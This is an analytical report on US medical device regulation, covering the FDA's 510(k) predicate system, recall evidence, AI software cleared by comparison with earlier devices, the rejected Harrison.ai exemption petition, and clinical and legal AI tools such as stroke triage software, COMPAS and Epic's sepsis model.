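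Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, started with 156 cleared devices that had a class I recall between 2017 and 2021 and looked back at their predicates. They could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of the 127 (44%) had a predicate with a class I recall. Devices with such predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a class I recall as matched devices (95% interval 3.6 to 11.4). The association is much stronger than in the larger study, and inherited flaws may explain part of it. But companies often cite their own previous model, and a fault in a part that both models share can lead to the recall of both. Some types of device, such as infusion pumps, are also recalled repeatedly regardless of their predicates.

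### Why recall counts are a weak measure of harm

The FDA uses "recall" for corrections as well as removals. A recall may mean a new instruction sheet, a software update or replacement packaging, and the device may stay in use. Each counts as one recall, however many patients the fault reached.

These counts largely miss some of the worst products. When companies stopped selling vaginal mesh in response to the FDA's study orders, this did not count as a recall. Surgeons had to remove DePuy's ASR hip from thousands of patients, but the FDA put its recall in class II, so a study of class I recalls would leave it out.

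Recall rates are also a misleading way to compare the routes to market. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* followed devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017. After nine years, the probability of a recall was 12.6% for cleared devices and 32.0% for devices with premarket approval, and the probability of a class I recall was 0.9% and 5.8%. Premarket approval is the stricter review, and its higher recall rates probably arise because it handles heart valves, defibrillators and other products that can kill when they fail, and because companies and the FDA watch those products more closely.

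Stricter review doesn't remove the need for that monitoring. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes a recent *JAMA* study which found that over a third of the high-risk treatment devices the FDA approved in the past decade had serious recalls. The recalled devices shared few features that could have warned reviewers.

### The da Vinci robot

Doctors still widely accept the da Vinci Si surgical robot, which was cleared in 2009 after extensive predicate creep. Its 50 ancestors include tools that freeze tissue, which were predicates for tools that cut with electric current, which were predicates for the robot's instruments. The FDA classifies the robot under "endoscope and accessories", a description for devices that look inside the body, although surgeons use it to operate.

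Lefkovich and Rothenberg call such products "leap" devices because they combine the functions of several familiar tools in a new kind of machine. They also suggest that a company could seek clearance for a "step" device it has little interest in selling, so that it can use the device as a predicate for a bigger change. They did not establish that any company had done so. They found 24 class II recalls for the Si and none in class I, and they conclude that extensive creep can still end in a safe device if every step has been adequately tested. People can rarely check that testing from the public files. Another team that traced the ancestry of surgical robots found clinical data for only 19 clearances (7.3%) and no supporting data for 73 (27.9%).

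A robot that is safe in the operating room may still not suit every operation surgeons use it for. In 2019 the FDA warned that the safety and effectiveness of surgical robots for preventing or treating cancer had not been established. A trial published in 2018 randomised 631 women with early cervical cancer to open or minimally invasive surgery, and about one in six of the minimally invasive operations used a robot. After three years, 99.0% of the open-surgery group were alive, compared with 93.8% of the minimally invasive group. The trial included too few robotic operations to judge the robot separately from ordinary keyhole surgery. But a harm of this kind, which appears years later as a returning cancer, would be unlikely to lead to a recall of the robot.

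### The case for keeping the route

Defenders of 510(k) can point out that most cleared devices are never recalled and that very few have a serious recall. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 class I recalls among 3,194 devices, or 0.3%. Recall counts miss some harm, but they would have to miss a great deal for the typical cleared device to be dangerous. Most cleared devices are products like scalpels, catheters and blood-pressure monitors, and laboratory tests can answer most questions about a small change to one of them.

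Requiring a trial for every change would be impractical. The sample studied by Everhart and colleagues averages about 2,200 devices a year. If each needed a trial of 500 patients, companies would have to recruit 1.1 million volunteers annually, many for trials too small to detect the differences being tested. Patients would wait longer for improvements, and some companies would keep selling an inferior older model to avoid the cost of a trial. Pinar Karaca-Mandic, the study's senior author, told Medical Xpress (*Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls*, 2023) that the process "energizes innovation and competition", though she wants more guidance for the riskier kinds of submission.

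This argument is strong for devices that doctors can easily stop using but weak for permanent implants, which surgeons may be unable to remove completely and whose faults can take years to appear. Zargar and Carr want to end the 510(k) route, while Heneghan and colleagues ask for mandatory clinical trials of implants. Heneghan and colleagues' narrower proposal fits the evidence better, because mesh and metal hips were both implants, and the danger came from a change of body site or design whose long-term effects the laboratory tests did not show.

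### What has changed, and what is still a draft

The FDA has made its firmest changes one product type at a time, by starting to require premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips and vaginal prolapse mesh. Manufacturers, doctors and the agency also set up a registry for pelvic floor treatments in 2016.

The agency has been more cautious about changing the route itself. In 2018 it said it wanted to move companies away from predicates more than ten years old, but it never adopted an age limit. A limit would have done little about mesh, because the immediate predicates of the meshes in Zargar and Carr's sample had been on the market for only 4.5 years on average, and the old, untested devices were further back in the chain. Everhart and colleagues also found slightly fewer recalls among devices with older predicates, perhaps because the older products' faults had already come to light.

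In 2019 the FDA introduced an optional version of 510(k) that lets a company show that its device meets published performance criteria instead of testing it directly against a predicate. The criteria exist only for well-understood product types, such as the dental implants listed in the FDA's *Recent Final Medical Device Guidance Documents*. The option therefore removes some weak comparisons but does not cover the new uses and combinations that caused the problems.

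The most relevant reforms are three draft guidances that the FDA issued in September 2023. *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* advises companies to choose a predicate with no design-related recall. The second explains when a 510(k) submission needs clinical data, for example when the new device has a different indication from its predicate or when doctors have discovered a new risk in the predicate. Both conditions applied to prolapse mesh. The third covers evidence for implants. None would be binding even in final form, and a company could still lawfully cite a recalled device.

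The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts all three on its "under construction" list, which ranks below the two lists of documents the agency intended to publish that year. The agency's priorities for fiscal 2027, published on 1 October 2026, include final guidance on AI-enabled devices and on surgical robots (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

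Robles (2026), in *Harmonizing Safety and Speed*, proposes using an algorithm to estimate each new device's risk of recall, so that reviewers can concentrate on the doubtful ones. But an algorithm trained on recalls would learn little about problems that did not lead to a recall, such as those with vaginal mesh products that companies withdrew themselves.

Meanwhile, the FDA is reducing the number of devices that need clearance. In April 2026 the manufacturers' association AdvaMed (2026) commented on a proposed list of class II devices to exempt from 510(k). In June the agency announced plans to exempt five more types that it had never classified, according to RAPS's *FDA to exempt five more unclassified devices from premarket notification*.

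## Medical AI cleared by comparison with earlier devices

Companies bring nearly all medical AI to the US market through 510(k) clearance, the route that DePuy used for its hip. The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices, compiled mainly by searching its published decision summaries for AI-related terms. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, counted 1,247 devices on the list, of which 1,195 (96%) had 510(k) clearance and only 16 were in class III. The FDA authorised 18 AI devices in 2016 and 235 in 2024. The list has probably passed Kim's total, because *How Far Can a 510(k) Predicate Stretch?* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, drew on 1,483 AI records from the firm's own database. More than three-quarters of the cleared algorithms are for radiology, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026).

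### Old software as a predicate for AI

Most medical AI relies on a machine-learning model, which engineers train on thousands of examples instead of writing its rules themselves. The examples might be scans that radiologists have already labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Companies usually fix those numbers before sale, so the model does not keep learning from patients.

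Many of these models have predicates that work quite differently. Muehlematter and colleagues (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third cited an immediate predecessor with no AI. In radiology, the AI's task also changed often along the chain of predicates, which the researchers considered a safety concern. Kim traces the chain for WRDensity, a device for assessing breast density on mammograms that the FDA cleared in 2020. It includes devices with and without AI, and it can be traced back only to 1991 because the FDA did not keep earlier records.

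A neural network can be cleared by comparison with an earlier program that used hand-written rules, because new technology blocks a clearance only if it raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. For example, reviewers can ask how accurately either kind of program measures breast density. Innolitics found that companies had moved from hand-written rules to neural networks without difficulty. The firm scores how much a planned device differs from its predicate on a 100-point scale, and the type of algorithm accounts for only 5 of the points.

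A device's category also determines its special controls, which are extra requirements for class II devices. Kim found that the five largest categories of AI device, which contain nearly half of all AI devices, have no special controls written for AI. The categories can also put very different products under similar scrutiny. For example, software that analyses snoring and software that looks for strokes are both in class II.

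### From head scans to necks, abdomens and ribs

The Israeli company Aidoc sells BriefCase, which checks CT scans as they arrive and alerts a radiologist to suspected emergencies so they can read those scans sooner. It does not make the diagnosis. BriefCase began with head scans. Its predicate, the earlier device it was compared with, was ContaCT, a program that flags suspected strokes on scans of the brain's arteries. The FDA had authorized ContaCT through the De Novo route as a new kind of device.

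Aidoc then used the clearance for head scans as the predicate for three products that examine other parts of the body. Innolitics' summaries of the FDA's files, including *BriefCase, RIB Fractures Triage (RibFx)*, describe what each product does and some of the evidence for it.

| FDA number and date | Scan | What the software flags | Evidence described |
|---|---|---|---|
| K190896, May 2019 | Neck CT | Fractures of the neck vertebrae | Time to an alert, compared with the usual wait before a radiologist opened the scan |
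| K193298, June 2020 | Abdominal CT | Free gas, a sign of a perforated bowel | Accuracy and time to an alert on 184 past scans from three sites, 67 of which showed free gas |
| K202992, April 2021 | Chest CT | Three or more fresh rib fractures | Accuracy on 279 scans |

Aidoc carried over the system for receiving scans and sending alerts from one product to the next, but it had to test separately whether each product could recognise its target problem, since bleeding in the brain looks nothing like a cracked rib. Innolitics reports that the rib software flagged 96.7% of scans with fractures (its sensitivity) and correctly left 90.4% of other scans unflagged (its specificity). The lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to be at least 80% for both measures, and it was 90.6% for sensitivity and 85.2% for specificity.

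Those figures do not show how useful the alerts would be in a hospital, where far fewer patients have the condition than in a study. Suppose 30 of a hospital's next 1,000 chest scans show three or more fresh rib fractures. At the tested accuracy, the software would flag 29 of the 30 but also about 93 of the other 970, so roughly three alerts in four would be false. Radiologists might respond more slowly once they noticed this, and each false alert could make another patient wait longer.

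The time comparison also did not show that patients would do better. According to Innolitics, Aidoc compared how long its neck software took to send an alert with how long scans had waited before a radiologist opened them. This shows that the alert could come first, but not that doctors would act on it. There is strong reason to expect faster reading to help in stroke, because brain tissue dies by the minute. Speed also matters when a bowel has perforated, but the gain from reading a scan of broken ribs an hour earlier is less obvious. Aidoc tested accuracy separately in each part of the body, but the benefit of an earlier alert remained largely an assumption.

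Aidoc has kept adding to the family. For one later modification, it cited six earlier BriefCase clearances and supplied no new clinical data, according to Innolitics. In November 2025 the FDA cleared a new version of the free-gas software two days after receiving the submission, presumably because little had changed. In January 2026 it cleared a single Aidoc product for body scans. The company had tested the product on 11 conditions, using past scans from six US sites, according to Innolitics. A French competitor, Avicenna.AI, named a BriefCase clearance as the predicate for its own triage software in 2024.

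### How far predicates stretch

Aidoc's moves are not unusual. Innolitics compared the body region each AI device examines with the region its predicate examines, in the 1,267 clearances where it could. The regions differed in at least 85 of these, or about one in 15. Counting devices that added or dropped regions raises the total to 173. At least 35 devices used a different type of scan from their predicates. Software for measuring ovarian follicles had a predicate that measured heart chambers, and a phone app for reading urine test strips had a desktop laboratory analyser as its predicate.

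Innolitics, the consultancy that made this count, is paid to help companies win clearances, so it benefits if distant predicates look routine. But it lists the FDA numbers of many examples, so readers can check them, and it describes its totals as minimums because it left out doubtful cases. The count is best used as a guide to the public records.

Innolitics tells clients that if a product is too different from any predicate, they can get an intermediate device cleared first and then cite that as the predicate. Bunkerhill, for example, won clearance for software that measures calcium in the heart's arteries, then for a version for the aortic valve, and then for a mitral valve version. These are the "step" devices that Lefkovich and Rothenberg described, though Innolitics says the intermediate product is often worth selling in its own right.

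Companies reach the limit of clearance by comparison when their software makes a new kind of claim. Innolitics found that new claims, such as predicting the course of a disease, had gone through the De Novo route, but that a new body region or scan type had never forced a company to take it. Artera makes software that predicts how cancers will develop, and it had to link its prostate software's predictions to patients' outcomes before the FDA authorised the software in July 2025. Ten months later, Artera won clearance for a breast cancer version by comparison with the prostate one, but it still had to meet the special controls the FDA had set for the first.

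### Whether similar models perform alike

Kim argues that substantial equivalence makes no sense for learned models. The shape and material of a physical device largely determine what it does, so two catheters of the same width and material will carry fluid in much the same way. A model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, determines much less of what it does. Researchers have used one type of neural network to recognise speech, read images and classify neutrino collisions.

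Even training the same architecture on the same data does not guarantee the same result. Kim cites an experiment in which four identical networks, trained from different random starting points, each learned some features that the others did not. In another experiment, copies of a language model retrained from different starting points varied in accuracy by tens of percentage points. Kim concludes that the FDA learns nothing useful from finding that two models have the same technology. When the technology differs, Kim finds it unclear what standard the agency uses to decide that a model raises no new questions. Kim proposes either regulating medical AI like drugs or setting up a new FDA centre for it.

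The argument about architecture is sound, and it is a strong case against clearing a model on its design alone. But Kim goes too far in calling the process "rubber-stamping" and saying that clearance requires no testing. In Aidoc's case and many others, the FDA asked for what Innolitics calls standalone performance in the new part of the body, meaning the software's accuracy without a doctor's help. As with the Pathwork cancer test, comparison with a predicate was the legal basis for clearance, but reviewers relied on a direct test of the new model's accuracy instead of inferring it from the old one's.

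The experiments with retrained models also suggest that such an accuracy test is good evidence only for scans like the ones in it. In one experiment, researchers retrained 100 copies of a language model. The copies scored within about a point of one another on the standard test and diverged sharply only on unusual sentences. Two scan-reading models could likewise match on a company's test scans but diverge on scans of another kind, as sometimes happens when a hospital buys software developed elsewhere.

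Kim's strongest point is therefore about how much evidence the FDA accepts. Innolitics reports that "Nobody was asked for outcome data" in the cross-region cases it describes. A company that follows a predicate usually has to show the same kind of evidence as the predicate's maker did, so if that maker never measured the effect on patients, later companies rarely have to.

### Missing trials and few recalls

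Kim cites a 2024 study that found a clinical trial reported in the public files of only 3% of authorised AI devices. Some companies may have run trials without mentioning them in those files. A test on past scans is often enough to show that software detects what its maker says it does, but it cannot show how doctors will respond. RSNA told the FDA in February 2026 that prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, were still relatively scarce and that most imaging models were trained only on past scans.

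Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have affected a device's AI. In August 2025, researchers reported in *JAMA Health Forum* that 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices had been involved in 182 recalls, about 43% of them within a year of authorisation. These early recalls suggest that makers missed some faults before sale. But the AI may be only a small part of a scanner or heart monitor, and the total includes recalls for other faulty components as well as for bad models.

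The low numbers are also weak evidence of safety. A broken hip implant causes pain, while software that misses a tumour leaves an ordinary-looking report. RSNA warned that failures in radiology AI "may be silent", appearing as missed findings or late diagnoses with no obvious malfunction. If doctors find the tumour a year later, they may have no reason to suspect the software, and the company may never hear about it.

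### Harrison.ai asks to skip review

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian radiology software company, asked the FDA to let makers that already had a clearance sell much of their later radiology software without review before sale. Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, published the terms. They covered triage software, like Aidoc's, and three other kinds: software that marks suspicious areas, software that assesses an area a doctor has marked, and software that does both. A maker with a clearance for triage software could skip review only for further triage software. A maker with a clearance for any of the other three kinds could skip it for all three. These categories made up about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's AI list, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*.

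Harrison.ai argued that slow and costly reviews were keeping useful products from American patients. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company predicted that the United States could be short up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and said AI assists with only about 1% of US diagnostic radiology. It described software that can check a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings at once. The company had received nine US clearances covering 13 conditions since 2022. At that rate, it would need about 30 years to reach 100.

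Much of the cost comes from multi-reader studies, in which radiologists read the same scans with and without the software to test whether it improves their accuracy. According to the American College of Radiology (ACR), the rules for detection and diagnosis software require evidence of improved reading but do not explicitly require this type of study. The FDA commonly recommends it, though. The petition would have let makers choose another method, which would have helped most with products that look for many conditions.

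In return, the makers would have had to monitor the software's performance after sale, put the instructions inside the program, let hospitals export its results, and supply it only to sites that trained their staff. The software would have stayed in class II, subject to inspections, recalls and the existing special controls. Companies could still have chosen ordinary 510(k) review.

Near the end of the first Trump administration, the US health department had made a similar proposal to lift reviews for several kinds of AI software. AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* reports that radiology groups objected, the FDA's own device staff found problems with the plan, and officials dropped it. Under the law, the new petition would count as granted if the FDA failed to respond within 180 days.

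### What the radiologists said

Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that Harrison.ai counted 48 public comments and that most opposed the petition. RSNA objected to the petition's central inference, saying that success with mammograms does not establish how a company's software will perform on lung scans, which differ in physics, typical image faults and patients. It said the petition treated engineering skill as clinical evidence.

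The college was more open to compromise. ACR (2026) reported that its members doubted that one clearance proves a company's quality control is sound for every kind of scan. They also feared that hospitals would have to check products without being paid for it, and that small hospitals might lack the means. If the FDA granted the exemption, the college wanted public summaries of every exempt product and mandatory participation in an independent national registry, which could compare a product's performance across hospitals. It partly agreed with Harrison.ai on costs, saying the FDA could consider relying on accuracy tests instead of reader studies if only doctors who can read scans unaided may use the software.

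Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* reported that software companies disagreed about the petition. Lunit and Quibim supported it. Lunit argued that repeating the clearance process for each update or new type of lesion brings experienced makers "diminishing returns for safety". RevealDx, which had just received its own clearance, asked the FDA to reject the whole proposal, as did the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include more than 200 health systems.

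### The FDA's refusal

The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026. *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices* (Carey and Aguilar, 2026) describes the agency's answers to the main arguments.

| Harrison.ai's argument | The FDA's answer |
|---|---|
| A clearance shows that a company can develop such software safely | It concerns one device, and its holder may have no experience of the work that went into that device |
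| Detection and diagnosis software can share one exemption | Finding a lesion and scoring one that a doctor has marked are different tasks and need different tests |
| Radiologists will notice faulty software because they see the scans | Nobody may know the true diagnosis until after the error has done harm |
| Monitoring after sale can replace review before it | The maker would decide what its product's risks required, and the FDA would have no way to assess the plan |
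| The record shows few adverse events | False positives do not appear as adverse events, and FDA review may itself have prevented some harm |

Breast screening shows why the FDA doubted that radiologists would catch the errors. When software marks an area on a mammogram, the doctor often cannot tell whether the mark is right without a biopsy, which may turn out to have been unnecessary.

The FDA also said that, for one category of detection or diagnosis software, it had paused its review of every submission it later cleared over several years to ask for more information. Carey reports that the reasons in each case included problems with the methods or results of performance testing, but Harrison.ai, quoting the same letter, says this was true in most cases. Many of the submissions came from companies that already had a clearance for similar software.

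Harrison.ai takes the figure as a sign that the FDA's demands need re-examining. That is a reasonable suspicion, because if every company falls short on the same point, the agency may be asking for too much or explaining its requirements badly. But the figure still weakens the petition, because reviewers found gaps in the evidence even from companies that already had a clearance. Under the proposal, those companies could have started selling with the gaps unfilled. The fairest test of Harrison.ai's claim would be whether experienced companies had fewer gaps than new ones, but the published accounts don't include that comparison or describe how serious the gaps were.

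In an ordinary substantial equivalence review, reviewers can ask for a test of the new product. Harrison.ai's petition would have exempted a company's other products from that review on the basis of one product. Companies would still have had to run tests under the special controls, but the FDA would usually have seen the results only if it inspected the company. Aidoc's neck, abdomen and rib software, for example, would have qualified for the exemption because of its head software.

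The FDA also concluded that it could not legally grant the exemption, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*. The refusal surprised some observers because the administration had told agencies to remove barriers to AI and the new head of the FDA's digital health centre had worked for a Harrison.ai subsidiary.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA suggested that Harrison.ai could reach some of its goals with a predetermined change control plan. A company submits the plan with its device, and if the FDA authorises it, the company can make the listed changes later without a new submission. Congress gave the agency this power for all devices, and the FDA issued its guidance for AI in December 2024. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, sets out the plan's three parts:

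- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, including the performance it must reach
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the protocol controls the risks

An imaginary company has software that finds neck fractures on scans from two makes of scanner, and it plans to add a third. The protocol might require the company to retrain the model on 2,000 scans from the new machine, test it on 300 others, and release it under the plan only if sensitivity is at least 90% and accuracy on the two older machines has not dropped. If the new version passes, the company records the result and releases the software. A change that the plan does not list goes through the ordinary rules, which may require a new submission.

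The plan works like a protocol in a drug trial. Parke-Davis could change the main outcome of a gabapentin trial after seeing the data, whereas a company with a change control plan has to meet a target that the FDA has already seen. A company could still get an inadequate version through by testing many versions, because each one has another chance of passing by luck, like each extra outcome in a drug trial. To prevent this, the protocol would have to limit the number of attempts or require new scans for the final test.

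If a later device cites a device with a plan as its predicate, it must be compared with the version that the FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan. A competitor therefore cannot claim equivalence to an updated version whose test results only the maker has checked.

The plans are optional and still uncommon. Innolitics counted 12 among the 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised in the second quarter of 2026. RSNA wants the FDA to make the plans compulsory and to let hospitals report poor performance directly to the agency, because a company may not see how its software behaves alongside other companies' products.

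Harrison.ai welcomed the suggestion but said the plans, as the FDA now runs them, do not solve its main problem. A plan saves the company another wait for review, but the company must still run whatever tests the protocol requires. If the FDA requires a reader study for each new finding, testing software that checks for 100 findings costs about as much with a plan as without one.

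## Three narrow AI tools used beyond their tested purpose

A company that wants to add a use to its medical software has to apply to the FDA or get a change control plan authorised in advance. But people can use AI tools in new ways without such permission. A stroke team can treat an alert as a diagnosis, a judge can consult a score designed for probation officers, and a hospital can switch on a model developed with data from other hospitals' patients.

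### Stroke alerts taken as diagnoses

Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke is triage software, like Aidoc's BriefCase, and is cleared only to move urgent scans up the queue. It alerts a doctor to signs of a blocked large artery or bleeding in the brain, without providing a marked-up image or analysis. But Kim points out that its underlying model must have learned to recognise strokes to flag them. Doctors might notice that the alerts are usually right and come to rely on them as a diagnosis. This use could then become standard care without anyone having studied it.

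The software's mistakes would do more harm if stroke teams took the absence of an alert to mean that no large artery was blocked. Suppose that 100 of a hospital's next 1,000 stroke scans show a blocked large artery, and the software flags 90 of them. If the hospital uses alerts only to decide which scans a radiologist reads first, the radiologist still reads the other ten, and those patients lose only the time an alert would have saved. If the stroke team relies on the software to rule out a blockage, those ten patients may miss an operation to remove the clot.

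The FDA warned doctors in a 2022 letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, that information from real-world use suggested providers might not know what the software is for. The letter added that a scan without an alert may still show a blockage, and that some products do not cover every artery in the brain. The agency repeated the reminder in July 2023 after a study it had funded, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues reminder on use of CADt devices*. Vivek Bansal, a physician quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, thought any over-reliance might come from teams trying to do the right thing under tight time limits.

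Some evidence therefore suggests that doctors misunderstand the software, but harm to patients is still only a fear. The FDA's letter gives no count of misdiagnoses and describes no injured patient, and Kim calls diagnostic use "conceivable". A 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues, which Kim cites, gives the fear some experimental support. In it, 457 clinicians diagnosed written cases with and without AI predictions. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while those from a deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11.

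### A probation tool in the courtroom

COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe, estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. Northpointe designed it to help prison and probation departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. It uses criminal records and an interview to rate the person from one to ten on the risk of offending before trial, of offending again and of violent offending. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose it as its statewide tool in 2012, and the reports that judges read before sentencing also included its scores.

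One of those reports concerned Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His COMPAS scores were high for all three risks. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

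Loomis argued that the use of the score had denied him due process because its formula was a trade secret, so he could not test its accuracy. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, replying that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record and dispute the result. That reply is weak, because correct answers do not show that the formula weighs them correctly.

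Loomis also objected that the score describes groups, not individuals. A young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision can score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. The court accepted the score as one factor among several and expected judges to overrule it where it did not fit, as corrections staff were predicted to do in about 10% of cases. Loomis also complained that COMPAS took account of sex, but the court reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so ignoring sex would make the scores less accurate for both.

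However, the court limited how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings:

- Northpointe treats the method as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors.
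- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study in Wisconsin. Such tools need constant checking as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

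The limits are difficult to apply. A judge may not use the score to decide on prison, but may weigh it when considering whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. For someone like Loomis, the second decision largely determines the first. The court was satisfied in his case because the judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, a claim a defendant has almost no way to disprove. In her concurrence in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, and that the majority had sometimes used the two words interchangeably.

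### What the studies of COMPAS had tested

Other states had tested COMPAS, with mixed results. In 2007, reviewers for California's prison department found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 California study found that the general scale reached 0.70, the conventional standard for such tools, but the violence scale did not. In 2012, New York reported satisfactory accuracy among people on probation.

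In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed defendants' scores in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend, about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had been rated as higher risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Researchers later proved that an imperfect score cannot be fair in both senses when the groups' reoffending rates differ.

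All these studies tested whether the scores predict reoffending. That is most of what a probation officer needs to know, but a sentence is also meant to punish and deter, and even a perfect forecast would not show how much punishment someone deserves. The Wisconsin court called a risk tool a "poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence.

In June 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, by equivant (formerly Northpointe), describes the ruling as affirming the use of COMPAS in sentencing, though it also quotes the court's condition that judges observe the limits. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in *Science Advances* that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time on the Broward data, and that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions did as well.

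The closest evidence on sentencing itself comes from a different tool, which gives Virginia judges a risk score for many non-violent offenders. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that the tool rated young defendants as high-risk, but judges considered them less to blame and were lenient with them.

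### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many US hospitals use, released a model that calculates a sepsis risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. Hospitals could switch it on without FDA clearance. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that 170 customers, with hundreds of hospitals between them, were using it by 2021.

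Epic told customers that its sepsis model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on data that had not been used to build it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five but missed about two-thirds of those who had sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

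New patients explain only part of the drop in accuracy. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted stays that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a doctor acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore got credit for identifying patients doctors were already treating. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use and left out alerts that came after a doctor had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of little clinical value.

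In 2022 Epic released a revised model that hospitals can retrain on their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained the new one. The revised model did better at all four.

False alarms are still common. When the model was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% of the patients it flagged at the University of Michigan had sepsis. That is almost the same as in 2021, though the old model had caught only a third of the cases. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first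 hour before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

Two other studies from 2026 show how much the result depends on the method. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a retrained copy at the hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, and compared its scores with three official definitions of sepsis. For the same patients and scores, the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition. It also varied with the mix of patients. Under the definition used in training, it was 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 for people admitted from the emergency department. Two-thirds of the visits were by people the emergency department had sent home, most of whom were easy to recognise as low-risk.

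Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the revised model without retraining at three hospitals around Boston. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, as most studies do, but 0.62 when they judged every prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. By the second method, there were about 24 false alerts for each true one. That method is closer to doctors' experience, because they receive alerts one at a time. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours, a common remedy for alarm fatigue, reduced the AUC to 0.53 because early false alarms silenced later correct ones.

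| Test | Version | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's own figures | Original | 0.76–0.83 |
| Michigan, 2021 | Original | 0.63 |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | Original | 0.65–0.84 |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | Revised, retrained | 0.82–0.92 |
| Dutta and colleagues, three definitions | Revised, retrained | 0.85–0.94 |
| Tuttle and colleagues, highest score per stay | Revised, not retrained | 0.86 |
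| Tuttle and colleagues, every prediction | Revised, not retrained | 0.62 |

Retrained copies scored 0.75 to 0.86 when Wong's and Dutta's teams judged individual predictions over the next 4 to 12 hours. Retraining may explain why Tuttle's figure is lower, but so may the method. Tuttle's team calculated accuracy separately for each hour of a stay and averaged the results, which gave the model no credit for predicting higher risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is more common. None of these studies measured whether the alerts save lives. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original model, and 95 had the revised one.

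### Radiology models on outside data

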